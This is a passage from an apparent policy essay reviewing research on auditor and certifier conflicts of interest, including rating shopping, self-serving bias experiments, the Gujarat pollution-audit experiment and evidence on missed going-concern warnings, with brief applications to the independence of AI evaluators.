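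For example, suppose three sellers have goods worth nothing, $50 and $100, and buyers know the mix but not which seller has which. The certifier offers all three the same certificate for just under $50. Buyers pay $50, the average value, for a certified good. They assume an uncertified good is the worthless one and pay nothing for it. All three sellers therefore buy the certificate, and the certifier collects almost $150.

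If the certifier instead revealed each good's exact value for a flat fee, the seller of the worthless good would not pay for certification, and the certifier could collect at most about $100. It earns more by being vague. Every seller has a certificate whatever the quality of the goods, so the certificate gives buyers comfort but no information about quality. When some goods are so bad that nobody should trade them, a minimal standard becomes useful, and the certifier screens out only those goods.

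Real certifiers often report only a pass or fail. *Coarse Grades* cites Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, which typically keeps exact results confidential. The voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much it uses.

Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In the example, a rival could offer the seller of the $100 good an exact report for $20. Once that seller left, the average value of the other two goods would be $25, and the seller of the $50 good would want an exact report too.

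*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) compares flat fees with fees that depend on the certificate awarded. A certifier that can charge more for a better certificate can reveal everything and still earn the maximum profit. With a flat fee, it has to group good and bad sellers together to earn the same profit. A regulator who bans result-based fees to stop certifiers from inflating results may therefore get vaguer certificates.

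Pollrich and Strausz assume that certifiers don't inflate results, so their model doesn't justify result-based fees. The effect also disappears if the certifier can't adjust what it discloses. Auditing standards largely determine the wording of an audit opinion, but AI evaluations have no equivalent. As Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can substantially influence the scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A rule about how evaluators are paid would also need a rule about what they must publish.

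### Shopping for ratings

Competition looks much less helpful if the seller can hide bad results. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond or other investment is to default. In the model, the issuer sees a proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the conflict of interest this creates, while others trust the rating completely.

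An agency in the model gives a good rating to an investment it believes is bad if the fee is larger than the chance of exposure times the agency's future profits. This is the reporting condition with L set to zero and d set to one, since a bad rating always loses the fee. Suppose the agency's analysis is right 90% of the time, and a bad investment has a 20% chance of default. The chance of exposure is then 18%. If the agency's future profits are $50 million, it gains from inflating the rating whenever the fee is above $9 million.

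If the chance of default fell to 5% in a boom, a fee of $2.25 million would be enough. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more rating inflation in booms, when investors are also more trusting and an issuer can gain more from a good rating. They also expect more inflation for important clients.

Ratings shopping can mislead investors even when every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies each wrongly give a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The issuer then has a 36% chance of getting at least one good rating, which it can publish while withholding any bad one. Trusting investors don't ask about the missing rating, so the issuer can charge them a high price, which drives away the investors who understand what has happened.

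As a result, two honest agencies produce a less efficient market than one honest agency, but a more efficient one than a single agency that inflates its ratings. Competition can also make agencies more or less honest. A second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first, so each agency earns less by inflating, but each also has less future profit to lose. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, so that the model itself determined an agency's future profits, a single agency was more efficient in every case.

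Buyers in Lizzeri's model draw the right conclusion from a missing certificate, but some investors in Bolton and colleagues' model draw no conclusion. This is one of the main reasons the models give different results about competition. The surveys of audit readers make it hard to assume that everyone would notice what is missing.

Bolton and colleagues also used the model to test reforms. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies under which issuers would pay for the initial analysis upfront, whatever the result. In the model, this removes the agencies' motive to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for the best one, so Bolton and colleagues would also make agencies publish every rating an issuer commissions. They warn that an agency hoping for repeat business may still want to please the issuer, and that one that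 has already been paid has little reason to work hard. A regulator may therefore need to check the agencies' methods.

Changing who orders the rating has drawbacks too. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) modeled how much effort rating agencies make and found that ratings contain larger errors when the company orders them than when investors do. But investors order too many ratings, and either arrangement can be better overall, depending on what people believe about the project beforehand.

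A listed company normally has one auditor and has to publish the opinion, so it can't collect several and choose the most favorable. It can still sound out auditors before hiring one, or replace an auditor who objects, which is called opinion shopping. An AI developer that can commission five evaluations and publish only one has the same freedom as the issuer in the model.

### Unknown quantities

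The dollar figures in these examples are hypothetical, and the real ones are hard to find. Outsiders may see an audit fee, but Simunic and Stein point out that it combines the price of the work with the amount of work done. A high fee could mean a large quasi-rent or a difficult audit. The chance of exposure is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how many auditors kept quiet and were never found out. In the starting case above, the auditor does better to stay silent if that chance is 5% and to report if it is 8%, and no model can determine which figure is closer to the truth.

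*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market in which evaluators depend on revenue from the AI companies they evaluate. When the simulated participants followed simple rules, market concentration rose slightly, though the increase could easily have been due to chance. When language models played the participants, concentration fell, but this version had a sample of only two.

The reporting condition also assumes that auditors know the accounts are wrong and weigh the consequences, but many may never make that calculation. An auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely come to believe that the client's estimate is reasonable, and the threat of exposure has less effect on someone who believes there is nothing to expose.

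## Experiments on auditors' judgement and pay

Some psychologists think that auditors come to see the accounts as their clients do, and seldom hide misstatements knowingly. In 1997 Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* that auditors cannot be impartial under the present arrangements because of self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants.

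### Practising auditors on different sides

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five cases for which American accounting rules had no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all $1.28 million of the fees as income in the year it received them. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company. All then decided whether to accept the company's accounting and gave the figure they thought was right.

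Auditors working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for an investor. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The company's auditors also gave figures more favourable to it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Experienced auditors were no different from newer ones.

The effect of eight percentage points is modest, but only a few words of text produced it, and no participant had a real client to please. The participants also had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

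One innocent explanation, though, is that someone advising an investor might reasonably apply a stricter test than an external auditor, who only has to decide whether the accounting is within the rules. The experiment also can't show whether the auditors believed their own answers.

### Paying people to be accurate

Moore and colleagues ran two laboratory studies, each with 112 members of the public, to find out what people privately believed. Participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a fictional company, and the buyer and seller then negotiated its price. Each agent advised their own side and also gave a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter saw. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within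 $3 million of that.

The agents' private estimates still favoured the side they worked for. In the first study, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the second, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

Agents realised that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents in the first study thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, although those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second study, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

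The first study also varied how agents earned their main fee. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some depended on the client to award them future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee gave estimates that favoured their own side. However, the study had only 56 agents in six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

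The fee did affect what agents told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. When these agents suggested a different valuation, it was usually more extreme in the client's favour.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people who have taken a side can't simply choose to be objective. The agents in their studies remained biased despite being offered $3 for accuracy, which is a small reward. Because every agent got the same offer, the studies can't show whether it reduced the bias. The agents were also openly acting as advocates, which auditors are not supposed to do.

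In the first study, the two sides' estimates averaged $13.7 million, very close to the professors' figure, so their opposing biases nearly cancelled out. An audit lacks this correction because only one side hires an auditor.

### Whether review and penalties correct the bias

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that pressure to favour the client builds up gradually, and that most professionals don't notice their conclusions shifting. They call this "moral seduction", and therefore advise scepticism when auditors vouch for their own independence.

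Some of these researchers draw strong conclusions about policy. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman told the American securities regulator to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions" and to eliminate the conflicts of interest. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore also rejected two milder reforms in a 2002 article, according to a summary on the reference site Management And Accounting Web. They argued that making auditors disclose their conflicts could increase the bias, and that stricter accounting standards would not help much because even a little ambiguity is enough to bias judgements.

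Experiments in which people answer a questionnaire alone may not show how auditors behave at work, where colleagues review their files, standards tell them what evidence to collect, and a bad opinion can damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, argued that the psychologists had paid too little attention to recent reforms, which changed the incentives of both auditors and their clients. After the Enron scandal, for example, the United States created the PCAOB and increased the criminal penalties for accounting fraud. Nelson wanted more research on the effects of these reforms.

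In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's. In their later paper, Moore and colleagues conceded that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud, and called this perhaps the most serious limit on applying the results. But they doubted that real incentives would happen to balance perfectly, because a client's displeasure is immediate and certain, while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely.

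That is a good reason to expect some bias to remain, but it doesn't show how much. A second partner's review might remove most of an eight-point difference, or years of working with the same client might make it much larger. Bazerman's advice to the regulator goes well beyond these experiments, none of which compared removing the conflict with better training or stronger sanctions.

### Laboratory audit markets

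Experimental economists include some of what the questionnaires leave out by running laboratory audit markets, where participants play managers, auditors and investors over many rounds and keep the money they earn. Auditors can win or lose business because of their past reports. The experimenter knows the truth, and so can count the false reports.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) found that auditors violated their independence significantly less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. In the reporting condition from the economic models, this change lowers the chance that an auditor who reports a problem will lose the client. The result supports letting investors choose the auditor, but most shareholders of a large company don't follow its affairs as closely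 as investors in a laboratory follow each round.

Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, compared four sets of rules. Managers had to keep an auditor for a minimum period, had to replace the auditor after a maximum period, had to do both, or faced neither requirement. Auditors were less willing to bias their reports in management's favour when rotation was required, with or without a minimum period. A minimum period alone did not have that effect.

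These markets mainly test deliberate choices, since the auditor usually knows what a truthful report would be. They show that auditors respond to who hires them and for how long, even if some bias is unconscious. But the participants play for small sums under simple rules, so the size of the effects means little outside the laboratory.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court ruling requires factories there that might pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

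Plants chose and paid their own auditors, but the rules included several safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report.

Few people trusted the audit results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about $500 for an audit, and some people said a report could cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $850, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements and making up the numbers.

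Working with the Board, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $950 from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
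- Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks, in which they repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically 10 days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned about $1,100 per audit, the next quarter $850 and the least accurate quarter $750.

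Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants that were still under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust from boilers), auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but the true figure was 59%.

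Bunching alone doesn't prove fraud, because plants might clean up just enough to comply. But then the backchecks would have bunched just below the limit too, and they didn't. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit for some very clean plants, presumably because inventing a passing figure was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. The table shows the results for all pollutants combined, calculated from the study's estimates.

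| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess reported as compliant | 29 points | 5 points |

The excess was therefore about 80% smaller under the new system. These figures also allow a rough version of the test for a comfort document, which is how often a false claim gets a clean report. Under the old system, 44% of readings were truly over the limit. Even if auditors passed every reading within it, they must have passed at least 65% of those over it. If they made up all the numbers without measuring anything, they would have passed about 85% of both kinds, and their reports would have been pure comfort documents. Under the new system the minimum falls to 14%, though the true rate could be higher if auditors also mistakenly failed some readings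 that were within the limit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in a draft of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors under the old system most often gave false passes for the pollutants most likely to get a plant into trouble. Many of these were water pollutants, which are cheap to measure, so the auditors seem to have been protecting their clients as well as saving themselves money and effort.

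Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The share of readings these firms reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' readings directly with backchecks, the estimated improvement was similar to the overall one but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

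Unconscious bias can't easily explain this, since the same firms behaved differently depending on who hired and checked them. But a pollution reading leaves much less room for sincere error than a bank's estimate of its bad loans. The reform also removed the conflict of interest, as Bazerman recommends, so it doesn't show that checks and bonuses would work on auditors who still depend on their clients.

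### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

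Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants because the Board saved its toughest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found a reading slightly over the limit, the Board threatened the plant with closure or cut off its power less than 10% of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. A very dirty plant therefore had much more to lose from a truthful report than one just over the limit.

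The size of the overall reduction is uncertain. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had polluted heavily before.

The researchers also tested extra inspections by the Board itself. Plants in that experiment received about three inspections a year instead of 1.4, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders. Early results showed more warnings but no significant drop in pollution. The estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits are more effective than more inspections.

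### Which parts of the reform mattered

Each treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or backchecks would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues did not have enough plants to test the parts separately, and they expected each part to depend on the others. An auditor might take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Auditors would still gain from being known as lenient if there were backchecks but no random assignment. Random assignment at the old prices would leave auditors without enough money to do the measurements.

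The 2012 draft includes a model of how backchecks work. A plant can clean up, accept the penalty that follows a truthful report, or get the auditor to lie. The auditor's price for lying depends on the chance of being caught, the future business at stake and the value of a reputation for leniency. Suppose an auditor's future business is worth $5,000, of which $250 comes from that reputation. With a 2% chance of being caught and struck off, the expected loss from lying is $100, which is less than $250, so the auditor gains from lying even without a bribe. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is $1,000 and the plant would have to pay an extra $750. Cleaning up or accepting the penalty might then be cheaper.

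The bonus for accuracy is the easiest part to examine separately, because it started a year after the others. Auditors were already reporting more pollution at treated plants in the first year, so some improvement came without the bonus. When the bonus started, reported pollution at those plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own.

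However, this depends on having the right trend, and something else could have changed at the same time. In their 2012 draft, Duflo and colleagues also applied the method to the share of readings reported as compliant. That share rose in the second year, whereas a bonus for honesty should have lowered it. They suggested that a simple trend was a poor fit for a pass-or-fail measure. They may be right, but this still leaves the evidence for the bonus weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

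Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks improve accuracy. Among auditors working under the old system, those who had recently had a client backchecked reported more accurately afterwards, perhaps because they realised that someone could now check the plants they audited under that system too.

### What the reform cost

Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year than the old ones, and that backchecks added $180. In the published article, they put the total cost, including some pollution-control equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. The benefit is very uncertain because they had no good estimates of the harm from pollution in Gujarat and instead used the taxes that China and Colombia charge on the same pollutants.

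When the study came out in 2013, the researchers were working with the Board to make the new system permanent. They proposed that plants continue to pay for audits, through the central pool, but no longer choose the auditor or the fee. In 2015 the Board began assigning auditors at random.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the results might weaken over time if, for instance, plants and auditors learned to bribe the people doing the backchecks. Better auditors also can't help with plants that avoid being audited. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a typical year, and there are signs that the dirtiest plants were more likely not to file.

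### Backchecks for AI evaluations

The backchecks worked because a second party could repeat each reading and compare it with a fixed legal limit. Some AI evaluations can be checked in a similar way. If an evaluator reports that a model answered 12 of 500 dangerous requests, someone else with access to the same version of the model can run the same requests. The answers may vary from one run to the next, as pollution does from day to day, but repeated tests can allow for that.

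Many safety judgements cannot be checked against a measurement. An evaluator may have to decide whether a model would behave well in situations nobody has tested, or whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. A second evaluator can give another opinion, but that doesn't show who is right if the two disagree, and they may agree because they share the same mistake. A bonus for matching the second opinion could even encourage evaluators to give the answer they expect others to give.

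Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check auditors, proposed by the economist David Rahman. To test a cashier, for example, an employer secretly adds $20 to the register and sees whether the cashier reports it. Testing auditors this way in Gujarat would have meant asking plants to pollute more. With AI, a regulator could have someone hide a flaw in a copy of a model that won't be released to the public, then see whether the evaluator finds and reports it. The regulator would know the right answer in advance, although an evaluator that finds planted flaws might still miss natural ones.

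Random assignment is also harder with few participants. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, so an auditor could offend one plant's owner and still have plenty of work. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so an evaluator assigned to one this year may need the same company's goodwill next year. Learning a developer's systems also takes time. In their 2012 draft, Duflo and colleagues suggested that financial auditors, who similarly need time to learn about a new client, could stay with an assigned client for about five years. That would save work but give the two sides longer to become close.

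Finally, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the Board could shut them down. A truthful report about an AI model gives the developer much less reason to change anything if no regulator, customer or insurer will act on it.

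## What company records show about wrong opinions

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to wait for an event such as a bankruptcy, a fraud case or a correction to the accounts to expose a wrong opinion. Bankruptcies are the easiest to use because neither the company nor its auditor can hide one.

### Companies that failed without a warning

A simple way to test audit opinions is to count how many failed companies had received a going-concern opinion, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson et al., 2013), a review of mostly American research, reported that roughly 40% to 50% of bankrupt companies had received no such warning. Bloomberg Law's *Nearly Half of 2023's Biggest Bankruptcies Lacked Key Warnings* (2024) found a similar share among the 20 largest public companies that filed for bankruptcy in 2023. The drug chain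 Rite Aid, for example, had disclosed financial troubles but not substantial doubt about its survival.

The British record looks worse. *Reward for failure*, a report by the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield, covers the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. In three out of four cases, the auditor gave no warning in the year before the collapse. *Pay and performance*, Brackley and Leaver's summary of the findings, adds that EY had warned about only 20% of its failed clients, and firms outside the Big Four about 17% on average. ICAEW objected that the researchers had neglected the role of company directors and of the government, which had dropped its planned audit reforms. Directors concealing a cash shortage could explain some of the missing warnings, though probably not most.

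These figures are enough for a rough version of the test for a comfort document. About half of the American companies that failed had received a report without a warning, as had three-quarters of the British ones. Even if auditors never warned about a company that survived, the absence of a warning would cut the odds of failure by only about half for American companies and a quarter for British ones.

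In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman found just 39 missed warnings in 183,979 compulsory Dutch audits between 2012 and 2020. The number is low partly because very few companies fail in any year, so almost any auditor would look good on this measure. Bosman also counted a warning as missed only if the company had a clean opinion and went bankrupt within 12 months of the date of its accounts. Most failing companies did not meet this definition. Of the 572 bankrupt organisations in the study, only 12% had filed audited accounts, or an exemption, on time in the year before bankruptcy. For a Dutch lender, overdue accounts may be a better warning sign than the auditor's report.

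Dutch auditors seem to be improving. In its *Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025), the Dutch regulator AFM reported that a growing number of companies that went bankrupt had received a warning first. It also interviewed people about why auditors still fail to warn about some bankruptcies. They mentioned too little independence from the client and a tendency to look for evidence that confirms what managers say, much as the psychologists would expect. But the AFM did not examine any audit files, so these causes are only the interviewees' opinions.

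### Companies that survived after a warning

Most companies with a warning do not fail soon afterwards. According to Carson and colleagues, 80% to 90% survive the following year. Bosman estimates that over 99% of Dutch organisations with a warning were not bankrupt 12 months after the date of their accounts, and 92% were not bankrupt after 36 months. In the United States, 19.6% of annual reports for 2025 carried a warning, according to Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*. Over 70% of those warnings were repeats, issued to companies that had survived the year since their last warning.

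An auditor's warning can be correct even if the company survives, though researchers often count such cases as errors. The warning means that the auditor has serious doubt about whether the company will survive, not that the auditor predicts bankruptcy. If an auditor correctly judges that each of 100 companies has a 20% chance of failing and warns about all of them, about 80 will survive even though the auditor made no mistake.

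When the pandemic hit in 2020, Dutch auditors issued 1,759 warnings, up from 504 in 2019, while bankruptcies among audited organisations fell from 70 to 35. The auditors' doubt was reasonable, because nobody knew how long the lockdowns would last or how much governments would spend to keep businesses from failing.

A warning can also affect whether the company survives. Managers may respond by selling a division or persuading a bank to extend a loan, so that the company survives partly because of the warning. But a bank alarmed by the warning may refuse to lend and cause the failure. Bosman considers the high survival rate evidence that this second effect is not strong.

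For the same reason, a failure without a warning isn't always the auditor's fault, since a sound company can lose its main customer a month after the audit. Researchers therefore also study whether warnings give investors new information. *Information Transfer of Bankruptcy Announcements* cites earlier findings that a bankrupt company's shares fall further if no warning came first, and shows that its competitors' shares also fall further. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) found that auditors' warnings are useful for predicting default, particularly for companies that few analysts follow. But auditors also miss available information. *Social media, firm distress, and going concern opinions* found that pessimistic posts strongly predicted failure but had little relation to whether the auditor had given a warning.

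### Who brings frauds to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied every reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Auditors revealed 14% of them, compared with 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% for the media and 6% for the securities regulator. In the version published in 2010, the auditors' share was about 10%. According to the NBER's summary of the study, people whose job was to look for fraud revealed just over 35% of the cases.

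The study also bears on the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. Dyck and colleagues found that concern for reputation was generally a weak incentive to expose fraud, except for journalists covering large cases. Money helped explain why employees came forward.

All of these percentages cover only discovered frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many remain hidden. Andersen's former clients suddenly faced extra scrutiny, which made any existing fraud more likely to come out.

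Suppose Andersen's clients and other companies had been committing fraud at the same rate, but extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients then led to three times as many discoveries among them. Ordinary scrutiny would then catch at most a third of frauds, and fewer if the extra scrutiny also missed some. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about one-third of frauds are detected and that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Their method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which is debatable because Enron was one of those clients.

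If auditors reveal 14% of the frauds that come out, and a third of all frauds come out, then auditors publicly expose about one in twenty frauds. This figure is rough because the two studies defined fraud differently. It also leaves out frauds that auditors stopped before the company published its accounts.

The auditors' share is even lower in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey in which members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described 2,402 cases they had investigated. Although 83% of the victims had audited accounts, external auditors first detected about 2% of the frauds, while tips uncovered 43%.

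But audits are not designed to find most of these frauds. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of an employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000, well below the materiality threshold at a large company. Only 6% involved false accounts. The median loss was a third lower at organisations with audited accounts than at those without, and half as large at organisations that used surprise audits. However, organisations that pay for such checks may be better run in other ways, and the data include only cases that members chose to report.

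### Restatements

A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is more direct evidence. If the corrected figures had a clean opinion, the opinion was wrong, though the auditor may still have followed the standards. (Some restatements cover only quarterly figures, which auditors review but do not audit.)

The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that around 3% of companies a year made serious restatements from 2005 to 2024, meaning they told investors to stop relying on their old accounts. Of these companies, 29% had changed auditors in the year before the announcement, compared with 11% of all companies in a typical year. These averages imply a yearly rate of serious restatements of roughly 8% for companies that had recently changed auditors and between 2% and 3% for the rest.

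The figures fit two explanations. A new auditor may find mistakes the old one missed or tolerated, or companies in trouble may be more likely both to lose their auditor and to have bad accounts.

Restatements have become much rarer. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counted 391 in 2025, the second-lowest number in 20 years, down from 477 the year before. Accounts may have improved, but the number would also fall if companies and auditors became less willing to admit mistakes.

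### Fees for other services

Companies often buy tax advice or consulting from the firm that audits them. This work makes the client more valuable to the auditor, so the model of when auditors benefit from reporting problems predicts that it makes silence more tempting. From 2001 the American securities regulator required companies to publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services, and researchers soon tested the prediction.

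In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used the new disclosures of 3,074 companies. They looked for signs that managers were adjusting profits, including unusual accruals. Accruals are profit that the company has not yet received in cash. If a company reports a profit of $10 million but took in $6 million, its accruals are $4 million. If a statistical model predicts accruals of $3 million for a company with its sales and equipment, researchers would treat the other $1 million as a possible sign of manipulation.

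Companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services had larger unusual accruals and more often narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Companies' share prices also fell slightly when they disclosed high non-audit fees.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They studied 1,158 companies in financial distress and found no significant relationship between non-audit fees and the likelihood of a going-concern opinion.

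Both results could be right. As the reporting model suggests, client pressure may sway an accounting estimate but not a going-concern opinion, because failing to warn of a bankruptcy is much more likely to be discovered and lead to a lawsuit.

The first result has held up less well. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), adjusted the accruals for each company's performance and found no link between the share of fees paid for non-audit work and accruals that raise profits. Larcker and Richardson, in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance* (2004), found the suspicious pattern in only about 8.5% of their sample, mainly at companies with weak governance. Elsewhere, companies that paid their auditors more tended to have smaller unusual accruals.

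The type of service may matter too. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used unpublished fee data to compare companies that restated their accounts with similar ones that didn't. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Fees for designing financial computer systems, a service Congress banned auditors from providing to their audit clients in 2002, had no significant link with restatements. Companies that paid their auditor more for unspecified other services had more restatements.

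Together, these studies don't support the claim that non-audit fees generally corrupt audits, though the fees may do harm at a minority of poorly governed companies.

### Large clients and former colleagues

Two studies did not find that large audit firms favoured the clients they depended on most for income, although an auditor should find it harder to stand up to such clients. In *Does size matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) measured each client's size relative to the other clients of the same local office. They found some signs that large firms treated the clients that mattered most to an office more strictly. In *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, Chung and Kallapur (2003) compared the fees from 1,871 clients of the five largest firms with the revenue of both the firm and the office. They found no significant link with unusual accruals.

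Evidence from China suggests that whether auditors go easy on important clients depends on the penalties. Chinese audit reports name the individual auditors who sign them, so researchers can measure how much a client matters to an auditor personally as well as to the firm. In *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (2010), Chen, Sun and Wu found that from 1995 to 2000 auditors were less likely to give a modified opinion to clients that were important to them personally. From 2001 to 2004, after China had strengthened investor protection, the relationship reversed. Large clients' failures attract the most attention, so a higher chance of punishment can outweigh the larger fee. But other things changed in China over those years, so the new rules may not fully explain the reversal.

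Auditors sometimes go to work for their clients. A former audit partner who becomes finance director knows how the audit team plans its tests and may be negotiating with old friends. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unusual accruals at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies whose executives had ties to the audit firm were more likely to get clean opinions. But *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no extra manipulation of profits when companies hired financial executives directly from their auditor. Since 2002, American law has required members of the audit team to wait a year before taking some senior executive jobs at the client.

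### Estimating the opinion another auditor would have given

Opinion shopping is harder to study because nobody sees the opinion that a dismissed auditor would have given. Early researchers in the US compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. On average, the new opinion was no more favorable to the company, so they concluded that shopping didn't work.

*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping* (Lennox, 2000) used a different method on British companies. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the same method to 19,273 American audits from 1996 to 1998, including 828 in which the company had dismissed its auditor. Lennox classed about 7% of the opinions as unfavourable, mostly going-concern warnings, and grouped all the others together.

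The estimate then takes four steps:

1. A statistical model predicts the chance of an unfavourable opinion from the company's previous opinion, profits, debts, size and other financial characteristics. The model also includes whether the company changed auditors, and allows a change to have different effects on different kinds of company.
2. Lennox uses the model to calculate two chances for each company: one if it keeps its auditor and one if it switches. Only one of these things actually happened. The other prediction comes from similar companies that made the opposite choice.
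3. Subtracting the second chance from the first gives the company's expected gain from switching.
4. A second model tests whether companies with more to gain were more likely to dismiss their auditors.

Three hypothetical companies show how this works.

| Company | Chance of an unfavourable opinion if it stays | Chance if it switches | What it does | Fits opinion shopping? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
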